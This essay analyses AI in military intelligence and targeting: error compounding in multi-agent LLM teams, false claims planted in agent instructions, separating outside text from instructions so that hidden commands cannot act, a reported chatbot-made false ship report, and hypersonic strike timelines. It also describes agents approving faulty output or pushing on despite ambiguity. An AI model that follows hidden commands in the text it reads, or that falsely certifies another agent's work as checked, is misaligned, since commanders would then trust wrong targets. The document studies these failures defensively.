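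In 2024, Chinese researchers from military institutes and civilian universities built an intelligence model from Llama, a model by the American company Meta, but warned that current language models generate too much false information to be used directly in open-source intelligence. Other Chinese researchers feared that foreign agencies would plant fake technical documents. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, also find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to see that AI could create vulnerabilities for an enemy to exploit. Haver adds that if developers fit a model to Communist Party ideology, its analysis could be less objective even if every source is genuine.

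### Defences and their cost in time

A provenance record would keep the fisherman's original post, the time it was collected, the translation and every later change, but it could not prove that the post is true. Software can save the record in seconds, while a reader who opens five originals at two minutes each adds ten minutes to a warning.

Checking posts with a physical sensor is the best protection against invented ones, because the enemy then has to put a real object in place to fool the sensor. But this can be slow. A drone 100 kilometres away that flies at 150 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to arrive, and a satellite may take hours to pass overhead and then have its view blocked by clouds. Sensors can confirm ships and launchers but not rumours or intentions, and every false post that staff check uses up time on the same few sensors.

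Engineers can separate data from instructions by having one component read the outside text and fill in fixed fields, such as place, time and object. A second component then chooses the next action without access to the original text. The extra step should take seconds per item. Human approval takes longer, if the design also requires it before the agent moves a sensor or sends a report outside the unit. At 30 seconds each, 40 approvals a day take 20 minutes. Separation limits what a hidden command can do, but a false location in the right field still reaches the second component unchanged.

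Having analysts evaluate the sources takes the most time. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to examine an account's history and contacts, 60 accounts take 20 hours, or two and a half working days. Khlaaf doubts that people can catch the errors at all when a model draws on thousands of data points. She is right if the reviewer has to repeat the whole analysis. But if the warning is based on five posts and the provenance record identifies them, one analyst can examine the accounts behind them in under two hours, which is reasonable before a strike on a building but far too slow when a drone is approaching.

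Krohley also wants the military to train personnel in the field to write structured reports of what they see, with academics working beside them. These reports would give analysts something to compare with what they find online. But observers need months or years to train, build local contacts and often learn another language, so they have to be in place before suspicious posts appear.

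## Experiments on how errors grow when agents feed one another

When a false post or an outdated record misleads one agent, that agent's report can mislead a second agent that never sees the original. Three calculations show how an error can grow as it passes between agents, and experiments with teams of LLM-based agents give a rough idea of how often this happens.

### Rare targets, long chains and repeated reports

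When targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones, as in the invented Maven example. Suppose this time that 100 of 10,000 objects are missile launchers, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 99 false ones. If 1,000 of the objects were launchers, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 90 false ones, and 91 per cent of its alarms would be right. An agent that receives only the alarms can't distinguish these cases without information on how common launchers are in the area.

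Each further step can add errors. Suppose a system takes ten steps to turn an image into a target nomination, and each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In general, the chance is pⁿ for n steps that are each right with probability p. It would be about 90 per cent for ten steps at 99 per cent each, and about 36 per cent for twenty steps at 95 per cent each.

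Real systems often break these assumptions. A checker that finds and fixes half the errors at each step raises the reliability of each step to 97.5 per cent and that of the whole chain to 78 per cent. Errors can also have a common cause, such as a blurred image. In the extreme case, all ten steps are right together or wrong together, and the chance that all are right stays at 95 per cent. But the agents would then agree even when they were wrong, so comparing their answers would not reveal errors. Some errors are also harmless. For example, a nomination may give the wrong colour for a truck but the right coordinates.

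Adding agents does not in itself provide a check on errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts agent teams with noisy circuits, in which redundant copies of a signal can correct a faulty one. Subagents usually work on different subtasks, all of which have to succeed. If one subagent identifies a launcher, another locates it and a third searches the no-strike list, a correct identification and a correct search can't fix a wrong location.

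Circular reporting can cause errors even if every agent copies its source perfectly. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a warehouse holds a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 99. Someone says in an intercepted call that it does, and such a report is nine times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by nine, giving 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3 per cent.

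If the same call also reaches the agent through an ally's summary and a daily briefing, and the agent counts these as three separate reports, it multiplies the odds by nine three times and arrives at 88 per cent. That figure would be right for three independent reports of the same quality, but these all repeat one call, so the probability should still be 8.3 per cent.

### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single LLM-based agent with four kinds of agent team. The study tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks covered web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line jobs and planning in the game Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget.

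| Arrangement | Who reads whose work | Tasks solved | Average turns | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents do not read one another's work | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents debate in rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator reads the subagents' work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
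| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some exchange between subagents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 measures how much extra computing work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The researchers estimated it from records of the agents' runs. The number of failed tasks rose far less. Independent agents failed at 63 per cent of tasks and a single agent at 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. The paper puts this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, although in its own averages the centralised team does about as well as a single agent and the decentralised team slightly better. Trace-level amplification also did not predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features, such as efficiency (p = 0.658, far above the usual threshold of 0.05).

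In the independent arrangement, no agent sees another's work, and a final step joins the answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The 17.2 figure is therefore not evidence that an error grows seventeenfold as it passes down a chain.

Results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9 per cent and a centralised team 63.1. Separate subagents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before it, the single agent scored 56.8 per cent, the centralised team 28.2 and the independent team 17.0. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns, while a team divided the job among three agents when only one was needed.

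### Does a second agent catch the first one's mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that when agents checked one another's work, they made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4 per cent, because structured figures are easier to verify. Teams whose agents worked independently, without any checking, made 4.6 per cent more errors than a single agent.

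The centralised team reduced some kinds of error more than others. The rate at which its agents left out something they had already established fell from between 16 and 25 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Numerical drift, the accumulation of rounding and unit-conversion mistakes, fell less, from between 21 and 24 per cent to 18.3 per cent. In the hybrid team it rose to 26.4 per cent, as agents passed rounding errors to one another. An orchestrator like the centralised team's might therefore restore a caveat that a subagent had dropped but miss a small mistake in converting coordinates.

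A capable orchestrator could not make up for weak subagents. In centralised teams on the web research tasks, a strong model helped more as a subagent than as the orchestrator. A likely reason is that an orchestrator can compare only what its subagents return. An army that used its best model to write the commander's briefing and cheaper models to read the sources might get better results by swapping them.

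*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, 2025) examined more than 200 runs of seven popular multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Missing or incorrect verification accounted for 13.48 per cent of failures. The paper concluded that a verifier is "not a silver bullet", though adding one check against the task's overall aim raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points.

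The checker's criteria therefore matter. A checker that confirms only that a target's coordinates have the right number of digits will approve the wrong building if its coordinates are correctly formatted. If it must also check whether the target serves the purpose of the operation, it may at least look up what the building is. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* extends the collection to more than 1,600 runs and reports that using several agents often brings minimal gains.

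*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list of failures to agents that conduct investigations, a task closer to intelligence work than writing software is. In 9.1 per cent of the runs, an agent checked faulty output and approved it. In 8.2 per cent, an agent checked the output incompletely or not at all. Approving faulty output is arguably more dangerous, because the next reader is told that it was checked and has less reason to check it again.

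Forecasting experiments in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) produced an example of such false confidence. The agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, criticism from its peers suppressed one agent's right answer. A second agent can therefore remove a correct finding as well as an error. These individual cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

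Outside observers may also miss these errors. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal. The researchers also gave several language models both the final answer and the correct one, and asked them to identify the cause of the failure. The models sometimes disagreed, even though they had the correct answer, which an agent reviewing a target nomination does not have.

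*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It can help engineers recognise how agents lead one another into mistakes, but not estimate how often discussion corrects them. The paper also warns that superficial monitoring could make unreliable systems appear more trustworthy.

### How a false claim spreads

In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a false claim in the first agent's instructions and measured how many other agents adopted it. They repeated this in six software frameworks for building agent teams. In LangChain and MetaGPT, which arrange agents in a chain, the claim spread one agent at a time.

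In the researchers' model, each agent that adopts the claim also raises the risk that others will. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of adopting the claim from any one other agent, its chance with three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Those three may all have taken the claim from the same source, as in the warehouse example. Above a certain level of contact between agents, a single false claim can spread rapidly through the team, much as an infection does when each patient infects more than one other person.

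The experiment measures how a false claim spreads once it is in the system, but not how often false claims get in. The researchers also put the claim in the agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow, so a false statement in an ordinary patrol report might spread less easily.

Connecting all agents to one another is probably a poor defence against errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites earlier experiments in which teams with a hierarchy withstood deliberately faulty agents better than teams whose members discussed as equals. In other experiments, agents did best with a moderate number of connections, which let useful findings through while limiting the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues' results also support this. Coordination failures reached 12.4 per cent in their hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and exchange between subagents, compared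 with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams.

### From finance and code to radar and drones

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict performance from the features of a model, a task and a team. Their formula accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in results that had not been used to fit it. For new combinations within the six task sets, it picked the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time, but it was poor at predicting the success rate on a task set they had left out. Since results from finance and software didn't reliably predict the success rate in Minecraft, they are unlikely to predict one for radar tracks.

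The general pattern is more likely to carry over than the numbers. Comparing satellite images, intercepted calls and shipping records resembles the financial task because different agents can examine each source at the same time. Finding a vehicle, fixing its position and tracking it resembles the Minecraft task because each step needs the previous step's result. This would suggest using several agents to gather evidence and as few as possible to follow a moving launcher, though the suggestion rests on an analogy rather than a measurement.

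The models also date from 2025 or earlier. In the experiments, adding agents tended to worsen results where a single agent already solved more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Newer models can do more alone, so teams may help with fewer tasks than before. The trials were also limited to a small number of tokens (word fragments), 4,800 on average, and a team allowed more might use a smaller share of them on messages.

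Military data brings difficulties that the benchmarks lack, such as rare targets, decoys and strikes that destroy the evidence of a mistake. Richard and colleagues add that outputs that are each valid can conflict when combined. One subagent might assign a headquarters' only drone to follow a launcher while another assigns it to photograph a ship, and each plan would pass a test by itself. When agents delegate to one another, a failure also affects the commander's picture of the battle sooner.

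Armed forces and intelligence agencies also keep information from one another, whereas the agents in most experiments share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that hold private information for different people or organisations. One of its failure types, "undiscovered capability", has no counterpart in Cemri's list, because it arises only when agents are separate. An allied agency's agent might have a recent photograph of the warehouse, while the agent that needs it has no information about who holds it.

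Research on military hardware has mostly concerned a different kind of error. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, examined how a targeting system moves when AI supplies the target's location, so that errors pass from software into a machine. They noted that few studies had done this. A turret that points a tenth of a degree to one side will be about 3.5 metres off at a distance of two kilometres. Engineers can calculate such an error in advance if they know how far off the location tends to be, but they have no comparable formula for the error introduced when a summary leaves out the word "possibly".

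### Checks that use different evidence

The detector described earlier raises 90 true alarms and 99 false ones. If a second agent with the same error rates checks each alarm by radar and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 81 of the launchers and only about one of the false alarms. It also rejects nine real launchers, which brings the total missed to 19 out of 100. If the second agent reads only the first one's description of the image, it has no new evidence and may well approve all 189 alarms.

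Independence is hard to achieve against an enemy who uses decoys. If 50 of the 99 false alarms come from decoys that fool both the camera and the radar, those 50 pass the check, and only 62 per cent of the confirmed alarms are right, instead of almost 99. A test on decoys would reveal this problem, which would not show up in separate measurements of each sensor's accuracy.

Using a different language model for the second agent is no substitute for using a different sensor, though it is cheaper. The two models may have learned the same mistakes, and even if they have not, they may be reading the same faulty report. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on the web research tasks. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. In debates, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model.

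### Uncertainty that travels with the claim

An agent should pass on an accurate estimate of how sure it is of each claim, so that the next agent can weigh the claim. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an older test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program performed well under perfect conditions, but after a subtle change it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* attributes the account to Major General Daniel Simpson.

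Suppose a second agent uses that program's result and is itself right 95 per cent of the time. If it accepts the 90 per cent figure, it will report a combined confidence of about 86 per cent, when the true figure is 24 per cent. Its arithmetic is correct, and it could have avoided the mistake only if the first agent had also passed on the conditions in which the 90 per cent was measured, such as the type of sensor and the viewing angle. The second agent could then compare those conditions with the image it has and lower the figure or refuse to use it.

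Agents also need to see the evidence behind one another's estimates. In one of the forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents that had to reach a consensus settled on the midpoint between their estimates. Averaging works poorly when one agent has strong evidence and the other has none. If one agent has a clear photograph of a launcher and puts the chance at 95 per cent, and another has seen nothing and puts it at 50, the average of 72.5 discards most of the information from the photograph.

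### Provenance that exposes a shared source

Circular reporting is easier to prevent than to detect afterwards. The agent that collects an item can give it a permanent identification number, which every later summary must keep. In the warehouse example, the intercept, the ally's summary and the daily briefing would all carry the same number, so the agent that combines them would count one report instead of three. Without the number, that agent would have to work out that three differently worded descriptions refer to the same call.

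Some duplicates will have different numbers. Two agencies may register the same satellite image separately, so the software should also compare the original files. Ten fake accounts that post about the same launcher have ten different numbers, even if one person wrote all the posts.

Provenance also shows which parts of a report came from a language model. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted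 signals and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* recounts that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's role. Both outlets rely on CNN, so neither independently confirms the story. CNN's sources are unnamed, and the military did not respond to its questions.

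If the account is accurate, AI made the original mistake and then helped present it in a format officers were used to trusting. If a note had identified the chatbot as the source of the claim about the cargo, they would have known to check that claim first. The operation was stopped because officials checked the original intelligence, which they could do only because somebody had kept it and they still had time to read it.

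### The option to say "unknown"

An agent that is allowed to answer "unknown" does not have to pass on a guess. Suppose the detector withholds 80 of its 189 alarms as unclear, and 15 of those are real launchers. Of the 109 alarms it passes on, 75 are true, so the share of correct alarms rises from 48 to 69 per cent. The 15 withheld launchers have to wait for a second look, and a commander who treats "unknown" as "nothing there" will miss them.

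In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents carried on despite an ambiguity, without asking for clarification, in 6.8 per cent of the runs. The next step can make this problem worse if its input form accepts only "military" or "civilian". An agent that has found no evidence either way must still choose one, so the form needs a third value for undecided cases.

Analysts then have to review the cases the system marks as unknown. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting, says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. If the system marked 5 per cent of 5,000 as unknown, analysts would have 250 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, that is 83 hours of work, which would take more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with three analysts on such shifts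 could give each case less than six minutes.

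## Hypersonic missiles: old data, short flights and little time to correct

Officials could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship because they found the error while the aircraft were still on their way. A missile that covers 1,500 kilometres in 17 minutes leaves much less time to find and correct an error.

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) and manoeuvre in the atmosphere. Long-range ballistic missiles also exceed Mach 5, but most follow a predictable arc once their engines have burned out. Some hypersonic weapons are cruise missiles with air-breathing engines. The US Army's Dark Eagle uses a two-stage rocket to accelerate a glide body, which then separates and glides to the target. The Army is also buying a ground station, TITAN, whose software proposes targets for long-range weapons. TITAN could work with Dark Eagle, but no public source shows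 AI output reaching a hypersonic weapon.

### Dark Eagle in late 2026

Dark Eagle carries a conventional warhead. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), gives a reported range of 1,725 miles (about 2,800 kilometres) and says the Army wants the missile for "time sensitive and heavily defended targets". A battery has an operations centre and four launchers with two missiles each.

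Army officers told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in December 2025 that the Dark Eagle missile can fly 3,500 kilometres and cover that distance in under 20 minutes, according to Rogoway (2025), in *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge*. The warhead weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kilograms) and scatters projectiles over an area about the size of the car park where they were standing.

The Army planned to field the first battery in 2023, but failed flight tests and a launcher fault delayed it. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who is responsible for the programme, told Breaking Defense on 19 November 2026 that the battery was ready for use worldwide, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready* (2026). A month earlier, the programme office had said training and maintenance work remained. Actualno's *С тригодишно закъснение* (2026), a Bulgarian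 summary of the interview, notes that Lozano's statement is the only public confirmation.

In *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, says there is too little data to judge the weapon's effectiveness in combat and expects enough only in early 2027. Early Navy tests of the missile, which the Army and Navy share, did not use realistic targets. Planners therefore have to use software that relies on uncertain damage estimates to work out how many missiles a target requires. The Army had also not yet finished testing how well the system withstands a cyberattack.

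### From a TITAN nomination to a launcher

TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node) is a station mounted on a military vehicle that receives imagery and signals intelligence from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* that on 1 September 2026 the Army announced orders worth 192 million dollars to Palantir and Anduril for eight production vehicles, in addition to ten prototypes. Colonel Jonathan Lipscomb, the project manager, says TITAN shortens the time from sensor to weapon through "automated target nominations".

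Major Dell Barnes, a product manager, told reporters that an analyst always approves a target before it goes to the units that could strike it. He also called this having a human "on the loop", a term that normally means a system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In such a system, a target nomination would go ahead if the analyst was too busy to stop it, whereas a system that needs her approval would hold the nomination until she had looked at it. The rest of Barnes's description suggests that TITAN waits for approval.

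Several Army sources describe parts of a route from TITAN to Dark Eagle. DVIDS's *TITAN*, a page from the US military's media service, says the station will send targeting information "directly to fires networks". The U.S. Army's *Prepare to Launch* says Dark Eagle communicates with the Army's command networks through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). The U.S. Army's *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* lists TITAN and new versions of AFATDS as parts of a planned kill chain. Breaking Defense reported that in an earlier Army experiment, weapon-matching software sent its recommended fire plan straight to AFATDS, where commanders could accept or reject it.

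The two systems have also been in the same unit. The 1st Multi-Domain Task Force received the first advanced TITAN prototype in 2024 (Glidewell, 2024, *1st Multi-Domain Task Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN*), and it already had a Dark Eagle battery. Soldiers could therefore probably pass a TITAN nomination through AFATDS to the missile crew. This is an inference from the published descriptions, none of which reports such a transfer.

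Accounts of exercises do not show whether AI supplied data for hypersonic missiles. *US Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon Battery debuts in Resolute Hunter exercise* (DeBooy, 2024) reports that the Dark Eagle battery worked with other headquarters for more than 72 hours in June 2024 and demonstrated its "digital kill chain", but does not mention AI. A year later the Army took the system to Talisman Sabre 2025, where Vannevar Labs says its agents were also used. *3d Multi-Domain Task Force Achieves Historic Effects and Interoperability Firsts* (Page, 2025) describes simulated Dark Eagle missions that tested long-distance communications, but does not connect them with the agents. Lipscomb told reporters that units at an August 2026 exercise in the Mojave desert received TITAN's targets and could act on them, but Lawrence does not name the weapons.

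Even with a direct connection, a battery commander could not decide alone to fire at a target on the screen. The Congressional Research Service quotes a description in which US Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces, authorises the missile's use under direction from the country's top leadership. According to DOT&E, regional commanders plan and carry out the strikes in coordination with Strategic Command. Both accounts involve several headquarters, and their discussions could easily take longer than the missile's flight.

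### The time budget

To hit a truck, the crew needs to know the truck's position, when it was observed there, what it is and how it is expected to move. The position must be accurate to within tens of metres because the warhead covers a small area. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2024), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, mentions analysts who swap two digits in a coordinate. Typing a latitude of 34.51 degrees instead of 34.15, for example, moves the aim point by 40 kilometres.

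The other three items are easier to lose as the data is passed on. A marker on a map looks the same whether the sighting is one minute old or an hour old, unless it includes the time of the sighting. An object's identity may be based on one blurred image, and its expected movement is always a guess.

The table shows how far a truck at 40 kilometres an hour can travel before a missile arrives from 1,500 kilometres away. The last row uses the average speed implied by the Army officers' figures, although a shorter flight might be slower on average because the missile spends more of it climbing.

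| Missile speed | Flight time | Truck's movement if the sighting is new at launch | Truck's movement if the sighting is 20 minutes old at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 km/s (subsonic) | 100 minutes | 67 km | 80 km |
| 1.5 km/s (about Mach 5) | 17 minutes | 11 km | 24 km |
| 2.9 km/s | 9 minutes | 6 km | 19 km |

A faster missile greatly reduces the error from the truck's movement during the flight, but it can't compensate for slow data. With a 20-minute-old sighting, almost doubling the missile's speed from 1.5 to 2.9 kilometres a second cuts the distance the truck travels between the sighting and impact only from 24 to 19 kilometres. Removing the delay and keeping the slower missile would cut it to 11 kilometres.

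A 20-minute delay is a sixth of the total time for a subsonic strike but more than half for a hypersonic one, which helps to explain why armies with fast missiles want fast software. According to Convery, the Army said that AI and autonomous systems cut the sensor-to-weapon time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in its Project Convergence 2020 test. He cautions that this was one engagement in a test environment.

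These distances are all far too large for a warhead that covers an area the size of a car park. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck crosses 100 metres in nine seconds. Unless the missile can find a moving target by itself near the end of its flight, it is useful mainly against trucks that have stopped. Missile launchers often have to stop to fire. Actualno, citing Bloomberg, reported that US Central Command asked for Dark Eagle in April 2026 for possible use against Iranian ballistic-missile launchers.

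Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 40 minutes and a satellite detects it after five. If a hypersonic missile takes 17 minutes to reach it, staff have 18 minutes to identify the launcher, get approval and fire. A subsonic missile would arrive more than an hour after the launcher had left. But if staff need 20 minutes just to process the image, the hypersonic missile would also arrive too late.

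### A mistake discovered after launch

A short flight also leaves less time to discover that the launcher is a fuel truck or a crane. If a satellite photographs the area once an hour, at least one new image will arrive during a 100-minute flight, but the chance of getting one during a 17-minute flight is about 28 per cent. Somebody then has to recognise the mistake, convince a commander and send an order before the missile arrives.

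The order also has to reach the missile. Newer versions of the subsonic Tomahawk can receive a different target by satellite link during flight. In their short, unclassified summaries of Dark Eagle, neither the Congressional Research Service nor DOT&E mentions any way to redirect or abort the missile after launch. Such a function may exist, but assessments of the risk of a wrong identification should not rely on it.

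A link for aborting a hypersonic missile in flight would be difficult to build. Air around the vehicle can become so hot that it forms an electrically charged layer, which can block radio signals. An enemy who broke into the link could also use it to stop a legitimate attack. A crew could instead send the missile towards an uninhabited area by default and require a second order to continue to the target, but then the missile would not reach its target if the link failed before that order arrived.

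A longer flight would help little when the target is a building and nobody doubts that it is the right one. The record of the school in Minab had been wrong for about nine years, and another 80 minutes in the air would not have prompted anyone to check it. Staff can check a fixed target days or weeks before launch, so the missile's speed is no excuse for skipping the check.

### Minutes for the defender

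The side under attack did not choose when the attack would come, and it may not know the missile's target or warhead. Convery notes that the speed, flight path and manoeuvres of hypersonic weapons make them harder to detect and leave commanders less time to decide.

Infrared satellites can often detect the rocket's hot exhaust at launch. Ground radar detects the missile later because the Earth's curvature hides low objects. A glide body at an altitude of 40 kilometres rises above a radar's horizon about 700 kilometres away, so at 1.5 kilometres a second it arrives about eight minutes later. A ballistic missile on a normal arc climbs hundreds of kilometres, so radar can detect it much earlier.

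Operators can't find a glide body's target just by extending its track. If the glide body can turn by 10 degrees when it is 700 kilometres away, it could land up to about 120 kilometres to either side of its present course. That area might contain an air base, a nuclear command post and a large city. Data fusion can combine satellite and radar tracks faster than a person can, but those tracks don't show what the glide body will do next.

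The warhead is even harder to identify, since radar can't show whether it is nuclear. China's DF-17 missile carries a hypersonic glide vehicle and entered service in 2020, according to the Pentagon report cited in Gândul's *Armata SUA a activat prima baterie de rachete hipersonice Dark Eagle* (2026). American officials regard it as mainly a conventional weapon but have said it might also carry a nuclear warhead. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is nuclear. Its air-launched Kinzhal can carry either type of warhead, and Russia has used it with conventional ones in Ukraine.

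Dark Eagle has only a conventional warhead, but an opponent has to trust American statements about that. A conventional strike could also threaten nuclear forces. If Dark Eagle destroyed a radar that serves both air defence and nuclear warning, the opponent might conclude that the Americans were preparing a first strike. Its leaders could then disperse their nuclear missiles as a precaution, and the Americans might take that for preparation to launch.

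Governments can lower the risk by giving notice of a launch. Russia warned Washington through a channel for reducing nuclear risks shortly before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, with conventional warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. An attacker that wants surprise is unlikely to give notice, and notice only helps if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the radar operators. They saw what could have been a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket soon turned away from Russia.

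### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile, then reported four more launches. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

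He reported a false alarm. In later interviews, he said that he had expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

It is unclear how close the incident came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar. But a confirmed warning would have reached leaders who already feared a surprise attack, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. All five reported launches came from the same fault in one warning system, so the last four alarms added almost no independent evidence of an attack, like the repeated reports in the warehouse example.

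Petrov's reasoning would be less reassuring with hypersonic weapons. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so officers had some time to check the satellite warning against ground radar. A hypersonic missile fired from nearby could arrive before they had done so. A report of five missiles would also no longer look odd, since a Dark Eagle battery has eight and an attacker might well use a few against a command centre.

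The political situation affects how an officer should interpret an alarm. Suppose a warning system detects every attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. If an attack happens once in 1,000 years, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If leaders think that a crisis has raised the risk of attack to one in ten per year, the same alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. A machine can do this calculation instantly, but somebody has to give it an estimate of the enemy's intentions, and in a crisis that estimate may be badly wrong.

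### Who decides on nuclear use

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the following month states that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Russia has not joined the Western pledges or the statement by Biden and Xi.

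The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so a president could comply with it while relying entirely on an AI-generated warning. The American review also covers the information given to the president, but it does not say how much of that information a person has to examine. An officer could therefore take part in informing the president by reading out an agent's summary without checking it.

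A president with eight minutes to decide would probably see a short statement that several sensors had detected an attack. He would need to know whether those sensors were independent and whether any had missed a missile it should have detected. A summary that left out a radar that had detected nothing would remove the kind of evidence that helped Petrov.

### Does speed require automation?

Convery argues that it does, at least in part. His paper first appeared in 2021, and MITRE reissued it for the 2025 presidential transition. He reasons that if both sides use AI to direct their weapons, a commander who slows the fighting down alone gives up the initiative. He therefore sees an "inexorable need" to remove some human steps between sensor and weapon, and fears that intelligence agencies will become the bottleneck if they don't automate.

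Convery has good reason to want machines to search images. He quotes Robert Cardillo, a former NGA director, who estimated that examining the next 20 years of commercial satellite imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. But that doesn't settle whether a machine should make the final identification or approve the attack. Convery writes that most leaders would reject strikes without human review. Brigadier General Ross Coffman said that in the 2020 test, AI located the targets and a human then agreed to shoot.

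Convery's plan for building trust is less persuasive. Analysts would compare their own results with the machine's in peacetime, and the need to question it would fade as it proved reliable. He compares this to how people came to trust satellite navigation. But a driver soon notices a navigation error, while decoys and destroyed evidence can hide a targeting error. A good record could also weaken the check that a commander relies on, as happened with Lavender.

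The missile's speed can also be a reason to check more before launch. In the example of the launcher that stops for 40 minutes, software that processes the image in 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes leaves more than 17 minutes before the crew has to fire. An analyst could spend ten of those minutes looking at a second image or a radar track, and the missile would still arrive in time. The software could also help commanders attack three launchers instead of one in the same period. How staff use the time depends on their orders and on how many targets their commanders expect.

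Commanders can do part of the check beforehand. They could approve strikes only inside areas that analysts had recently found free of civilians, only on certain types of launcher, and only if the last observation was less than ten minutes old. A nomination that failed any of these conditions would go back for review. This would protect against an unnoticed delay, but a convincing decoy in an approved area would still pass.

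For the defender, the case for automation depends on the type of response. An interceptor may have to launch within seconds, and a false alarm usually just wastes a missile, although the Patriot accidents show that the result can be far worse. Nuclear retaliation can be slower if some of the forces would survive an attack. A country with missile submarines at sea can wait for a second sensor, or even for an explosion, before it retaliates. A country that fears losing most of its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes is under more pressure to act quickly, and better warning software would not remove that fear.

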